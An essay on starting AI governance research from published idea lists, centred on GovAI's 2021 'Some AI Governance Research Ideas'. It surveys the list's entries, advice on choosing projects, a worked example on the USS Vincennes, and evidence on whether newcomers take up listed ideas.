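# Starting AI governance research from published idea lists such as "Some AI Governance Research Ideas"

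## What the 2021 list contains

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, norms and incentives that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is a neighbouring technical field that tries to make AI systems behave as their builders intend. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, wrote that safety deals with how to build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. Governance questions belong mostly to political science, economics, law, history and security studies. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks, including great-power war, entrenched totalitarian rule and highly capable AI systems whose aims conflict with human values. He also warned newcomers that getting up to speed could take several months, even though the field was so young.

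Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. According to GovAI's own history, it began as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021 because Dafoe took a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explained that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and that the centre's status at the university depended on his position there.

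In its annual report for 2020, GovAI counted nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Its fellowship that year admitted seven people, about 5% of those who applied. Alexis Carlier had joined during 2020 as a project manager. GovAI directed anyone interested in working with it to Markus Anderljung, who was deputy director before he became head of policy, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2021, Anderljung was head of policy and Carlier was head of strategy. GovAI reported that both had spent several months of that year working on the centre's departure from Oxford.

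In June 2021 Anderljung and Carlier published a collection of project ideas from people at GovAI. They explained in a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's online forum, that junior researchers often wonder what to work on, and they hoped the collection might help. They had asked colleagues for ideas on "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work that gives great weight to effects on the far future. The ideas are in a separate document dated 3 June, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021).

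### Idea lists and research agendas

An idea list is a published collection of research questions that its authors invite other people to work on. An entry is one of these questions, along with any background, sources and methods its author supplies. A research agenda is usually broader. It sets out the questions of a whole field or organisation, and a reader who wants a project has to narrow them down to one.

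Dafoe's 2018 document is an agenda in this sense. He divided the field into three clusters and explained them by analogy with building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do and when, much as a builder needs to know the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the competing motives of firms, governments and publics, who correspond to the city's developers and residents. "AI ideal governance" is the master plan, the arrangement everyone would choose if they could cooperate. Dafoe admitted in the preface that the agenda can feel like a "firehose" of questions. He said he had deliberately left out strong advice on what to prioritise because he thought the community needed a vast range of work and individuals should specialise by comparative advantage, interest and insight. His simplest rule of thumb was to begin with whichever questions "most grab you".

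The two kinds of document differ in how specific their questions about inequality are. Dafoe asked how countries would respond to potentially massive increases in inequality and unemployment, and whether their responses would help or hinder other efforts at global governance. In Anderljung and Carlier's collection, the economist Anton Korinek tells the reader to pick one application of AI, such as warehouse robots or customer service chatbots, and work out its equilibrium effects on workers, meaning the effects after wages and jobs have adjusted. He suggests a model for this that he and Katya Klinova had just published. A researcher could start on Korinek's question by choosing an application and trying the model, whereas Dafoe's would first need to be narrowed a good deal.

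The boundary between an idea list and a research agenda is loose. Anderljung and Carlier list Dafoe's agenda first among other places to look for projects, ahead of question lists from 80,000 Hours and the research group AI Impacts. They also note that published papers often mention possible extensions. Some of their own entries are broad enough to count as small agendas.

### The eighteen ideas

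The document has 19 headings. One of them, "Compute Governance ideas", only introduces the four entries beneath it, so the number of ideas is 18. Apart from that group they come in no evident order. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Kind | Entries and their authors |
|---|---|
| History | US nuclear strategists in the early Cold War (Zaidi); existential risk concerns around nanotechnology (Garfinkel) |
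| Economics | Transformative AI and inequality (Korinek); bubbles, winters and AI (Anderljung); strategic-trade theory (Anderljung) |
| Military and nuclear risk | Human-machine failing (Ding); nuclear safety in China (Ding) |
| Law and policy | A California effect for AI (Anderljung); structured access to AI, with lessons from synthetic biology (Shevlane) |
| Self-governance | Lessons from self-governance in AI (Anderljung and Lintz); how government intervention and self-governance relate (Lintz); broader impact statements (Shevlane) |
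| Compute | Compute funds; compute providers as a node of governance; China's access to cutting-edge chips; analysis of compute providers as actors (all Anderljung) |
| Other | Common memes about AI (Garfinkel); mind reading technology (Anderljung) |

Both history entries use an older technology as a source of lessons. Ben Garfinkel had the impression that many futurists of the 1980s and 1990s thought transformative nanotechnology might be imminent and might wipe out humanity. He wanted to know how common that belief was and whether the evidence of the time supported it, because he saw significant continuity between those futurists and the people now worried about AI, including his own colleagues, who might be repeating the same mistakes. He thought a researcher could make a lot of progress just by talking to participants such as Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson.

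The economic entries call for more varied kinds of work. Korinek proposes measuring the effects of an AI application, then asks how developers could redirect a harmful one and what a particular country's safety net would do for displaced workers. He wonders, for instance, whether benefits could rise automatically when labour's share of income falls. Anderljung asks whether AI investment behaves like the financial bubbles described by the economist Robert Shiller, which grow when investors act on beliefs about what other investors believe and reality is slow to correct them. He suggests case studies, from the railway frenzy to the dot-com years, or a comparison of inputs such as funding and numbers of PhDs with the dates of seminal papers. The comparison might show whether past "AI winters", the periods when enthusiasm and funding fell sharply, slowed research at all. His third economic idea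 is a literature review on how much a country gains from an industrial champion like Airbus, to help judge whether governments have good reason to build champions in AI.

Jeffrey Ding wrote both military entries. One is about accidents in which military software works as designed but its users still make mistakes. The other is about China's investment in AI-enabled systems for detecting nuclear attack, and how Chinese analysts judge the stability of their own deterrent. Ding cites two scholars who disagree. One holds that Chinese analysts worry far more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. The other argues that Chinese forces prioritise strict control against unauthorised use over ensuring that they can always fire. Few beginners could attempt to settle the question, which would require Chinese-language sources. Ding also passes on a warning from a programme officer in the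 field that few experts on nuclear command and control are left.

In law and policy, Anderljung asks whether strict Californian rules on AI would spread elsewhere. Toby Shevlane's entry on structured access starts with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which customers could use through a controlled interface but could not copy. Laboratories that print DNA to order face a comparable problem, since they have to screen requests for dangerous sequences. Shevlane wanted someone to find out why screening had fallen short in the cases where it had, and whether the proposed remedies would also work for AI. He wrote that some familiarity with biology would help but might not be necessary.

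Self-governance means the rules that companies and research communities impose on themselves. Anderljung and Alex Lintz list a decade's worth of examples, including company ethics boards, Facebook's Oversight Board and OpenAI's move to a capped-profit structure. They suggest studying where each idea came from, what pressure produced it, how people received it and whether it worked. The findings should help the researcher decide what they would put in place if they controlled a company like Google. In a separate entry, Lintz considers how voluntary measures may head off regulation or give regulators a model to copy. He proposes studying how older industries came to behave responsibly or, like tobacco, only pretended to. Shevlane's remaining idea is a case study of a conference's requirement that authors reflect on the broader impact of their work.

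The four entries on compute, meaning the chips and computing power behind AI systems, cover who should get subsidised access, what suppliers should monitor, how far to restrict China's supply, and how much influence suppliers have.

Anderljung's entry on mind reading fits none of these groups. He asks when brain scanners and other sensors might reveal people's thoughts and emotions, how that would affect diplomacy, policing and politics, and whether longtermists should want it to happen. He says that his knowledge is limited, that a PhD in a relevant area would probably help, and that some findings could be dangerous to publish.

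Anderljung wrote eight of the 18 entries alone and one with Lintz, so half the list is wholly or partly his. Lintz wrote one alone, Ding, Garfinkel and Shevlane two each, and Waqar Zaidi and Korinek one each. Only seven people contributed, though GovAI had counted 30 researchers, affiliates and collaborators a few months earlier, so the list reflects their interests, especially Anderljung's, more than what GovAI as a whole thought important. Several contributors stayed close to their own research. Shevlane was writing a book chapter on structured access, and Zaidi had published a report with Dafoe in March 2021 on early plans for the international control of nuclear weapons. This probably helps beginners, because the person who posed the question already knows the relevant literature.

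### A full entry and a thin one

The entries vary enormously in how much they provide beyond the question itself. Zaidi's entry on nuclear strategists, the first in Anderljung and Carlier's document, is close to a project proposal. He asks what kinds of experts advised the United States on nuclear strategy from 1945 to the end of the 1950s, how they affected policy, and how they could have had a larger impact. He says this matters because people who hope to influence AI policy from a similar position should raise or lower their expectations depending on how much the strategists changed.

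Zaidi says that published sources would be almost enough for this research, and that visits to American archives would be optional. He calls the existing literature "disparate and scattered" and expects that connecting it would itself produce new insights. He also says that histories of strategy have mostly not looked closely at the strategists' impact. He suggests studying eleven individuals, including Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and Albert Wohlstetter, and three organisations, of which the RAND Corporation is the key one. His footnotes give a student 19 books to start with, sorted into three groups. Six are histories of nuclear strategy, beginning with Lawrence Freedman's *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*. Twelve are studies of the strategists and their institutions, and the last is a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner.

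Garfinkel's entry on "common memes" has two bullet points and fewer than 150 words. He says that pithy arguments, simple analogies and commonly cited facts often shape how a community thinks about a subject, or at least give a window into its thinking. He proposes listing the memes about AI that circulate in different communities, then judging which are misleading. His two examples are "Data is the new oil", from policy circles, and "paperclippers", from people worried about existential risk, meaning AIs that pursue a trivial goal to catastrophic lengths. The project might show what kinds of communication about AI governance would be most useful.

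Garfinkel doesn't specify which communities the researcher should cover, which texts to use, how often a phrase must appear to count as common, or by what standard it misleads. Whoever takes on the idea must settle these points first, and they make up most of the research design. The project does have the advantage of requiring no archive, foreign language or mathematics. Garfinkel's nanotechnology entry is much fuller, so this one is probably brief because he hadn't developed the idea further.

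### What the compilers claimed and offered

Anderljung and Carlier acknowledged the unevenness, made no strong claims for the questions, and did not present them as the field's top priority. Each idea represented only the view of the person who wrote it. The ideas were not necessarily original, although the compilers had tried to point to existing work and to contact the people doing it before publishing.

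"Some AI Governance Research Ideas" describes its projects as ranging from a few months' work to a PhD or several years of research, but it doesn't label individual entries by length. Zaidi's project could plausibly take either a few months or several years, depending on how many of the eleven strategists one covers, and a newcomer has little basis for making that estimate alone.

Anyone interested in an idea could write to GovAI, which "may be able to help you find mentorship, advice, or collaborators". People planning to work independently could also write, so that GovAI could keep them from unknowingly duplicating each other's projects. In a few entries, Anderljung also referred readers to people outside GovAI. In the entry on California, he said that two of them probably knew much more than he did.

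The EA Forum copy of the post gives an email address for this, while the copy on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI, links to a form. An early commenter on the EA Forum praised "the google form you've linked to", so that copy probably linked to the form at first too.

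## The arguments for and against picking a project from a list

People who advise junior researchers disagree about how to use a list like Anderljung and Carlier's. Some would have a newcomer choose an entry and start work. Others see the entries as examples to adapt, and still others would start with a reader, an important problem or a mentor.

### Taking an entry as it stands

Picking a project from a list lets beginners use some of the judgement of experienced researchers. According to *Research skills*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people considering research careers, often only an expert can identify a particularly promising question, because the experts in a field will already be taking the most obvious opportunities. A beginner can't easily tell whether a question is open because everyone missed it or because several people tried it and gave up. Experienced researchers often can, and they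 tend to have more ideas than they have time to pursue, so they can list the spare ones for others.

80,000 Hours tells beginners not to obsess over being original, since they can learn a lot by writing up what they already understand. A first project is mainly a chance to learn to read sources, build an argument and finish something, and coming up with the question as well makes that harder. A list entry may also come with a reading list and a person to write to, as Zaidi's did, which people working on their own ideas have to find for themselves.

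Effective Thesis, an organisation that coaches students on dissertation topics, has made the 2021 entries easier to pick from. Its page *Governance of artificial intelligence* quotes several of them and groups them by discipline. Garfinkel's entry on "common memes" is listed for students of communications and media, and Zaidi's entry on nuclear strategists is among the historical case studies. Students can apply for coaching to refine the topic they choose.

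Ding's entry on military accidents seems to count against the objection that researchers give away the ideas they value least. He later published a full study of the subject himself, *Machine Failing* (2024), so he evidently thought the idea deserved his own time. This is reassuring about the quality of the list, but a newcomer who takes an idea from it risks being halfway through the project when the person who proposed it publishes first.

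### Using entries as templates

Luke Drago wrote five example projects for participants in a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety and governance. He expected a few people to use them unchanged but hoped most would treat them as "a template for their own ideas". In one, the participant studies whether the structure, authority or composition of an existing international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, could be a model for AI. The participant can substitute the World Trade Organization and keep the rest of the plan, including the final paper or blog post. Another example is to analyse one of the many AI laws proposed by states or regions, either on its own or against a national proposal.

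BlueDot Impact runs a course on AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It encourages participants to find their own projects because trying to do so is probably good experience, but it offers a list as a fallback and invites people to adapt it. One suggestion is to use one's specialist knowledge to "red-team" a model, meaning to probe it deliberately for harmful behaviour. BlueDot warns that this is still too vague to be a project. As a concrete version, it suggests that someone from financial technology could test whether the language model Llama 2 could help criminals get around British banks' identity and money-laundering checks. Adapting the list in this way lets participants apply a suggested method to a question from their own work that few list writers would have thought of.

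A published paper can serve as a template too. Anderljung and Carlier's tip about possible extensions applies to papers the reader finds compelling. Hultsch and Lutz (2020) are more cautious in *Tips on Doing Impactful Research*, a handbook for Effective Thesis students. They note that many papers end by calling for further research, and they advise giving these calls little weight without another reason to think the direction is important. The two pieces of advice are compatible if "compelling" means that the reader has such a reason. But beginners turn to lists because their sense of what is compelling may be unreliable.

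The handbook doesn't rank existing questions above new ones. Hultsch and Lutz send students to several collections of existing questions. To find new ones, they recommend explaining one's ideas to somebody else, which exposes the uncertain parts, or working through a complete set of categories, such as every sector of the economy, to look for gaps. They also suggest considering what will matter in about 15 years, when the student will have built up expertise. They tell students that either route will require them to do the thinking themselves.

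Adapting an entry also takes some judgement. A student who swaps the atomic energy agency for a body without inspectors may have removed the feature that made the comparison worth making. The entries themselves also vary in quality. Jaime and Teun, who compiled a list for the AI safety network ENAIS, say they spent less than 30 hours on it and did not look into what had already been done. They tell readers to check for existing work, and suggest that anyone who finds some could review it, flag its errors or collect the different views in one report.

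### Starting from a reader, a problem or a mentor

Akash Wasil, who supervised research fellows in Cambridge in the summer of 2024, would start with the intended reader. In *Advice to junior AI governance researchers*, he describes a common failure in which someone finds an interesting topic, spends several months writing a paper of 20 to 50 pages and then realises that nobody in particular can act on it. He recommends naming specific individuals the work should influence and, ideally, talking to some of them before starting. He also thinks a policy memo or draft legislation may be more useful than a long paper. One commenter thought it "not crazy" to spend half of a project's time talking to people. The forum post *On what research policymakers actually need* gives some support for this advice from a policymaker's perspective. It quotes a former senior American official who worked at the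 Department of Commerce and thought most academic research was neither helpful nor designed for running policy programmes.

Some evidence suggests that involving readers early helps. Kellner's *Choosing policy-relevant research questions* reviews a British project in which government researchers planned a study of farmers' priorities with policy teams, then invited policymakers to put their own questions to farmers in focus groups. The researchers believed that this made both the questions and the findings more relevant. Kellner also reports a 2016 review of earlier studies that found support for formal ways of involving decision-makers in research. However, the researchers in the farming project worked for the department they were trying to influence, and a newcomer may struggle to get even one official to answer an email.

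A list can draw on far more consultation than the 2021 list, which had seven contributors. To find the ten most important questions for British forestry, organisers surveyed 1,600 researchers, policymakers and woodland owners. The 481 replies contained more than 1,500 questions, which the organisers cut to 140. At a two-day workshop, 43 people reduced these to 47 and voted by secret ballot on the final ten. But Kellner's review says it isn't clear whether such exercises lead to research that policymakers use. Wider consultation would make a list less dependent on a few people's interests, but it might not make anyone act on the answers.

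Starting from a decision that someone faces now can also be too short-sighted. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when most policymakers weren't thinking about AI. Few officials would have asked for that work then, but the center's researchers later testified to Congress on the subject. Wasil makes an exception for such cases because he expects there may be periods of only a few weeks when governments want a plan, which is too little time to write a good one from scratch.

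Zach Stein-Perlman's remarks favour starting from the most important problem one can see. In AI Impacts' *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* (2023), he picked seven pieces and noticed that most tried to answer a very important question directly, such as what AI companies should do or how outsiders could verify that they were following rules. He also thought he would have been very enthusiastic about five of the seven from their proposals alone. He admitted that this partly reflects selection, since he mostly reads what he expects to like, and that he had not engaged deeply with some of the pieces. Several also needed resources that beginners lack. One was a survey sent to 92 leading experts, and another drew on interviews with 97 AI researchers.

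80,000 Hours tells a story about Richard Hamming, who annoyed his colleagues by asking what the most important question in their field was and then why they weren't working on it. But it gives this advice to people who have learned their craft and are established enough to have some freedom. It tells beginners to find good mentors first.

A mentor's current work may be the easiest place to start. The mentor knows the literature, wants the answer and will probably notice if the question stops mattering. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who try research alone should not put much more time into working that way if, after about a month, they have neither positive feedback nor much sense of progress, since many researchers need mentors and colleagues. But finding a mentor can be difficult, and lists are most useful to people who don't have one.

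### Should a beginner practise choosing questions?

These advisers agree on a good deal, including the value of narrow questions and early feedback. They disagree about whether to practise the skill of choosing a question immediately or later. They also make different assumptions about whether people finish listed ideas and whether the ideas stay current. Both are factual questions that the record since 2021 can help settle.

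Choosing good questions is clearly an important skill. 80,000 Hours lists identifying important questions that one can make progress on first among the skills for AI policy research. It also cites the physicist William Shockley, who found that a few researchers produce far more papers and patents than the rest. He suggested that a researcher's output is the product of several abilities, including thinking of a good question. If there are eight such abilities, somebody who is 50% better than average at each has an expected output about 26 times the average (1.5⁸). On this theory, being bad at choosing questions reduces the value of a researcher's other abilities.

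But the same arithmetic also gives beginners a reason to borrow a question. Someone who is half as good as average at choosing questions, and average at everything else, would immediately double their output by borrowing a question of average quality. So Shockley's theory explains why researchers should eventually learn to choose questions, but it doesn't show that they should choose their own for their first project.

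BlueDot Impact wants beginners to practise, but in a note beside one idea about AI strategy, it warns that such work may not suit less experienced participants because they have limited context on the field.

Hultsch and Lutz suggest practising with less effort by keeping a running document of ideas and showing a handful of them to a few people with more expertise. They pass on criteria for comparing the ideas, including importance, whether a workable method exists, whether others are likely to do the work anyway, how much one would learn, and whether the answer has a clear audience. How much each criterion matters depends on the person. Learning may count for more in an undergraduate thesis, and demonstrating competence may count for more when one wants a research job. If Stein-Perlman is right that he can usually recognise good research from the proposal, an experienced reader should be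 able to give useful advice on a page of ideas. That page can include entries from a published list as well as the beginner's own ideas.

Drafting five questions and asking for opinions on them seems the best answer to the disagreement, although the evidence is thin. The advisers mostly generalise from their own experience, and none of them compares beginners who chose their own questions with beginners who borrowed theirs. But drafting the questions and getting opinions takes days, whereas a bad choice can waste months, and it lets beginners start practising at once without relying only on their own judgement for the whole project.

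### An illustration: three months on human-machine failing

As an illustration, suppose a newcomer with three months to spare picks Ding's entry, "Human-Machine Failing", from Anderljung and Carlier's document.

Ding asks how AI will affect the risk of military accidents and whether past software failures can help answer that. He points out that engineers usually define a software failure as code that doesn't meet its requirements, which leaves out accidents in which the code worked as intended. His main example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the official investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system performed flawlessly. But it displayed key information on smaller screens that the crew had to call up in the middle of a crisis.

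Ding suggests reviewing how people and machines interacted in accidents like this one and the "friendly fire" incidents involving Patriot missiles. Another approach Ding suggests is to study how organisations learn from accidents, since some observers have noted that nothing similar happened with Aegis in the following thirty years.

The newcomer should soon discover that Ding has done most of the review of accidents himself. In *Machine Failing*, he examines the Vincennes, the Patriot incidents of 2003, a fatal collision involving the USS John McCain in 2017 and the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift. He argues that much of the danger arose years earlier, because contractors developed the systems in a fixed sequence and heard from operators only near the end, when changes were difficult and expensive. A beginner is unlikely to improve on this in three months. But the article is mainly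 about how software contributes to accidents, so there may be more room to study what organisations fix afterwards.

The article also makes the question easier to narrow. The Aegis display had no indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, though an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued for one. Operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on scratch pads. By one reconstruction, the system also automatically gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and the old number ended up attached to an American aircraft that was landing. A researcher could follow up either of these faults or the smaller screens.

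| Part of the project | In this illustration | What Ding's entry supplies | What the newcomer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of the three faults did the US Navy correct after 1988, and when? | The broad question of how organisations learn | The three faults and the time limit |
| Cases | The Vincennes, then the Patriot if time allows | Both cases | The order of priority |
| Sources | An online forum on computer risks, Paul Scharre's 2018 work, *Machine Failing*, official reports and hearings | The forum and Scharre | Ding's later article and the official records |
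| Reader | A named official who writes requirements for AI-assisted weapons | Nothing | The person, and a way to reach them |
| Product | A six-page memo giving the evidence for each fault and any correction | Nothing | The format and length |
| Stopping condition | A check in week three and an end to research in week ten | Nothing | Both dates |

Ding provides a good subject, two cases and some places to look. The newcomer still has to decide exactly what to ask, for whom and when to stop, so taking an entry from a list gives some practice in choosing a question while keeping the number of choices manageable for a beginner.

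The sources need some care. In *Machine Failing*, Ding reports that the 153-page official investigation of the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Someone who relied on it would learn much more about the crew than about the design. A report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, may be more useful on testing. It appeared three weeks after the accident, but the GAO had finished its interviews months before, so hindsight is less likely to have influenced the findings.

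If the Navy left all three faults uncorrected, better displays would be a poor explanation for the thirty years without a similar accident. If it corrected them quickly, better displays could be the explanation, but so could better training or luck.

By the end of week three, the newcomer should have shown the question to the intended reader and checked whether the records are public. If somebody has already published the answer, or if the records for two of the three faults are classified or missing, the newcomer should switch to the Patriot. Ding cites a 2005 review that describes as puzzling the lack of a robust fix for the Patriot's known problem in telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Otherwise, research ends in week ten. The newcomer should list any fault without a clear record as "unknown" in the memo and spend the last weeks writing and getting comments.

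## Whether newcomers carry out listed ideas

The newcomer who took on Ding's question is hypothetical. Nobody appears to have said publicly that they chose a project from Anderljung and Carlier's list and finished it, though somebody may have done so. Uptake means that a person chose an entry because of the list and carried the work through to a result. Outsiders rarely see how the choice was made, because researchers seldom record where they got their questions.

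### How far the 2021 list travelled

The list reached places where people look for projects. Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism community, added it to his EA Forum directory of research-question collections. When he last updated the directory, in December 2022, it had 19 collections under AI policy, strategy and governance alone, so a reader who started there had to choose a list before choosing an idea. Students could also find some of the list's entries on Effective Thesis's topic page.

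Fifteen posts and comments on the EA Forum and LessWrong link to Anderljung and Carlier's post. Most are comments, overviews of the field or other lists of ideas. Only two are research, and both are about compute.

GovAI probably had the best evidence of uptake, because people used its form to tell it which ideas they meant to pursue. Under the post, Aird wrote that he'd be interested to hear later how many people had done so and "how much good stuff came from that". The only person who replied thanked him and hoped the list would be helpful. GovAI doesn't seem to have published an answer since.

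GovAI's annual report for 2021 includes the list among the year's essays and other public work but mentions nobody who used it. Garfinkel, by then acting director, wrote in the same report that the paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had resulted in a $15 million foundation, so GovAI was evidently willing to report consequences when it knew of them. But the report came out in January 2022, seven months after the list, and the compilers had said that even the shorter projects would take a few months.

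### Reports from people who keep lists

The most direct evidence about such lists comes from Aird's review of his own directory. He still thought it was a useful post, but people had used it less than he would have guessed. He knew of no case in which he was sure that someone had used it to pick a research project and then completed that project. It had substantially influenced two later collections, one by 80,000 Hours and one by the forum user Lizka, but he had seen no clear signs of impact from those either. Aird found this "kinda surprising and sad".

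Lizka's collection of humanities research ideas for longtermists appeared within a week of GovAI's. Lizka asked readers to say if any of the ideas changed their decisions, for example by leading to a paper or thesis. Nobody seems to have reported such a change in the comments.

EdoArad, another forum user, published a list of research projects for aspiring effective altruists in 2019. He later commented under Aird's directory that nobody had contacted him to take one on. He had also gone through the list in one-to-one conversations with people who wanted to join EA Israel, a national effective altruism group, and do some research, but that had "very limited success" too. The conversations are stronger evidence than the lack of messages, because these people had already expressed interest and were talking to someone who offered to help.

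EdoArad suggested several explanations. Making a noticeable contribution to research is difficult, and even small steps can be intimidating and slow. People also find it hard to motivate themselves to work alone on somebody else's problem. Most have their own passions and views of what matters, and they may not see why they should focus only on "subquestion 3.5.1". He thought people might be more willing to take on such problems if they could expect recognition for good work, learn or display a skill, or work with others.

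EdoArad's proposed remedy was an open call for collaborators around the world on one small problem, ideally with an organisation that wanted the answer and perhaps a prize. He had already tried something similar on a smaller scale by starting a local research group directed towards the work of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but it hadn't worked out. The participants would have had collaborators and an organisation likely to be interested in their results, so these may not be enough, although he thought a global version might do better.

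Aird replied that he had heard similar reports several times and no longer found them surprising. He had expected more people to take up the questions, because many didn't seem to need very specialised skills and the community had plenty of curious people looking for something to do. He thought payment and an organisation to work in would help most people, but he doubted that everyone with some spare time needed them.

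At first he hoped a better list would solve the problem, and he drafted a proposal for a central, editable database to help people choose projects and do them. He later dropped the plan and turned to other approaches, including research training programmes that would give more people good mentors. In August 2022, in a discussion under GovAI's announcement of its policy team, he said he still updated the directory whenever he learned of a new collection, but generally recommended that people entering research look for more structure, mentorship and feedback.

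One reader had a better experience with Aird's directory. In a comment on it, the reader called it very practical and said they returned to it from time to time for guidance on what to research next. They also recommended it to others and thought it might have helped bring about "a lot of good outcomes", but didn't name any finished project.

All of this evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of people and leaves out those who used a list without telling anyone. Suppose each person who finished a project from a list had a one in five chance of telling the compiler. If three people finished, the compiler would hear from none of them about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With 15 people, that would fall to less than 4% of the time (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035). On these made-up numbers, hearing nothing would be evidence against heavy use but only weak evidence against occasional use. Aird may have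 been especially unlikely to hear from users, because his directory links to other people's lists and users might write to those people instead.

Nobody has published the number of serious readers for any of these lists either, so the share who finish a project is unknown. Three finished projects would be an impressive result from 50 serious readers but a poor one from 5,000. Compiling a list may take only a few days, so it could be worthwhile even if the rate is poor. For a newcomer, though, the rate matters a great deal, and EdoArad's conversations suggest that it is low even among people who have asked for a project.

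### A more successful list in technical research

Lists seem to have worked better in mechanistic interpretability, a technical field that tries to identify which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. When the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published its own project ideas, it said that earlier lists, including the researcher Neel Nanda's "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", had been very useful to people entering the field.

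Apollo did not say how many people had done this or name any of their projects, and it had some reason to think well of lists because it was publishing one. But its researchers work on interpretability themselves, so they were in a position to know how others had started. Nobody seems to have said anything as favourable about a governance list. In July 2024 Nanda added a notice to his own list saying that it was two years old and "fairly out of date", and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on.

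Idea lists probably work better for quick experiments than for policy questions. Someone with a small model and free software can often run a first test within days and see whether an idea is promising, and other researchers can check the result by running the code. Someone writing about policy may need months to produce a full argument, and then must find a knowledgeable reader to judge it. The small steps that EdoArad called intimidating are easier to take when a single clear graph counts as progress, and early results may make a question from a list feel more like one's own.

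Policy questions also tend to need more context. An experimenter can test a claim about a network without knowing anyone in the field, but someone studying what compute providers should monitor needs to know what the companies already do and what governments are considering, much of which may not be written down.

The difference may have other causes. Newcomers to technical work may be more willing to take any reasonable problem because a finished experiment shows employers that they can program. They may also have had better tutorials. Determining how much the form of the questions matters would require comparing similar people who used the two kinds of list.

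A few of the 2021 ideas are fairly close to quick experiments. Anderljung suggests comparing funding and numbers of PhDs with the dates of seminal AI papers, which a newcomer could begin in a spreadsheet. If speed of feedback is what matters, a newcomer would be more likely to finish that project than Ding's on nuclear safety in China.

### Later work on the listed topics

Researchers did go on to study several of the topics on the 2021 list, and it would be easy to give the list the credit. The best match concerns NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, which in 2020 began requiring authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work. Shevlane's entry in Anderljung and Carlier's document asks five things about this requirement:

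- what led the organisers to create it and design it as they did
- whether they had watered it down for 2021, and if so why
- whether criticism from researchers threatened its existence
- whether it succeeded in making researchers consider the possible harms of their work
- whether conference organisers are well placed to change institutions in the field

In November 2021, five months after the list appeared, Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier released a dataset of the impact statements from all NeurIPS 2020 papers. According to GovAI's summary, they added information on the authors' type of affiliation, location and subject area, built a simple tool for exploring the data and did an initial quantitative analysis.

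The dataset helps mainly with the fourth question. The statements show which harms authors chose to write about, but not whether they had considered those harms before or changed their research as a result. They also don't show why the organisers made their decisions, including the switch to a checklist in 2021, which Shevlane had planned to learn about by interviewing organisers from both years. The dataset covers the part of his entry that a researcher can study by collecting and counting documents, which fits the idea that the more experiment-like parts of a policy question get done first.

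Even this work probably didn't come from the list. Carlier compiled the list and co-wrote the paper, so he hardly needed the list to find the topic. Ashurst and Anderljung had also published an article on the same requirement with several colleagues in February 2021, and Shevlane's entry cites work by Ashurst from 2020. GovAI's researchers were already interested in the subject, which probably led to both the entry and the dataset.

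Publication dates are even more misleading for the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of European Union rules to spread to companies and countries outside the EU. Charlotte Siegmann and Anderljung finished a study of this effect for AI in 2022. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical research that AI governance needs, cites it on how policies spread between jurisdictions. Anderljung mentioned in his entry on California that he, Siegmann and others were already exploring the question, so matching listed topics with later publications would wrongly count the study as a success for the list. Ding's later article on military software is another case of a contributor pursuing his own idea.

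Lennart Heim's September 2021 series *Transformative AI and Compute* is a more plausible case of influence. Heim had a background in electrical engineering and spent about 300 hours on the series, partly to test whether the topic suited him. He was therefore close to the sort of reader Anderljung and Carlier had in mind. He cited them on why compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, and sent readers to their list for research questions.

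But Heim did not say the list gave him his project. Much of the series covers trends in computing hardware and how to forecast them, which the list's four compute entries leave out. He also put his own research questions in a separate appendix. By August 2022 he was the compute specialist on Anderljung's policy team at GovAI. The list may have drawn him further into the subject, or it may have been a useful reference for work he would have done anyway.

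The other piece of research that links to the list, a March 2022 post called *Compute Governance*, has a clearer origin. It examines whether ordinary processors could compete with specialised AI chips, a question its author took from a training technique in a 2019 machine learning paper. The post cites the list only as a reference on what compute governance is.

Sometimes a topic similar to a listed idea appears in print without any visible connection to the list. The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, from October 2023, draws lessons for AI from nanotechnology, much as Garfinkel had proposed. But it discusses the fear of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, whereas Garfinkel was mostly interested in futurists who feared human extinction. The comparison between AI and nanotechnology is obvious enough that people can easily arrive at it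 independently.

If someone submitted a form before starting a project and later finished the paper, that would be good evidence that the list caused the project. An acknowledgement in the paper would be nearly as good. Without either, an unusual overlap in detail would still suggest the list's influence, for instance if a student with no connection to GovAI studied the same eleven strategists that Zaidi had named. Even if the list did cause the project, the student might otherwise have written an equally good paper about something else, in which case the list would have changed the topic without adding to the amount of research.

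### How GovAI's fellows choose now

GovAI's current fellowships give newcomers much more help choosing a project than the 2021 list did. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows do independent research on a topic of their choice. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with input from their supervisor. Research managers also help them decide which project and what kind of output would be most valuable.

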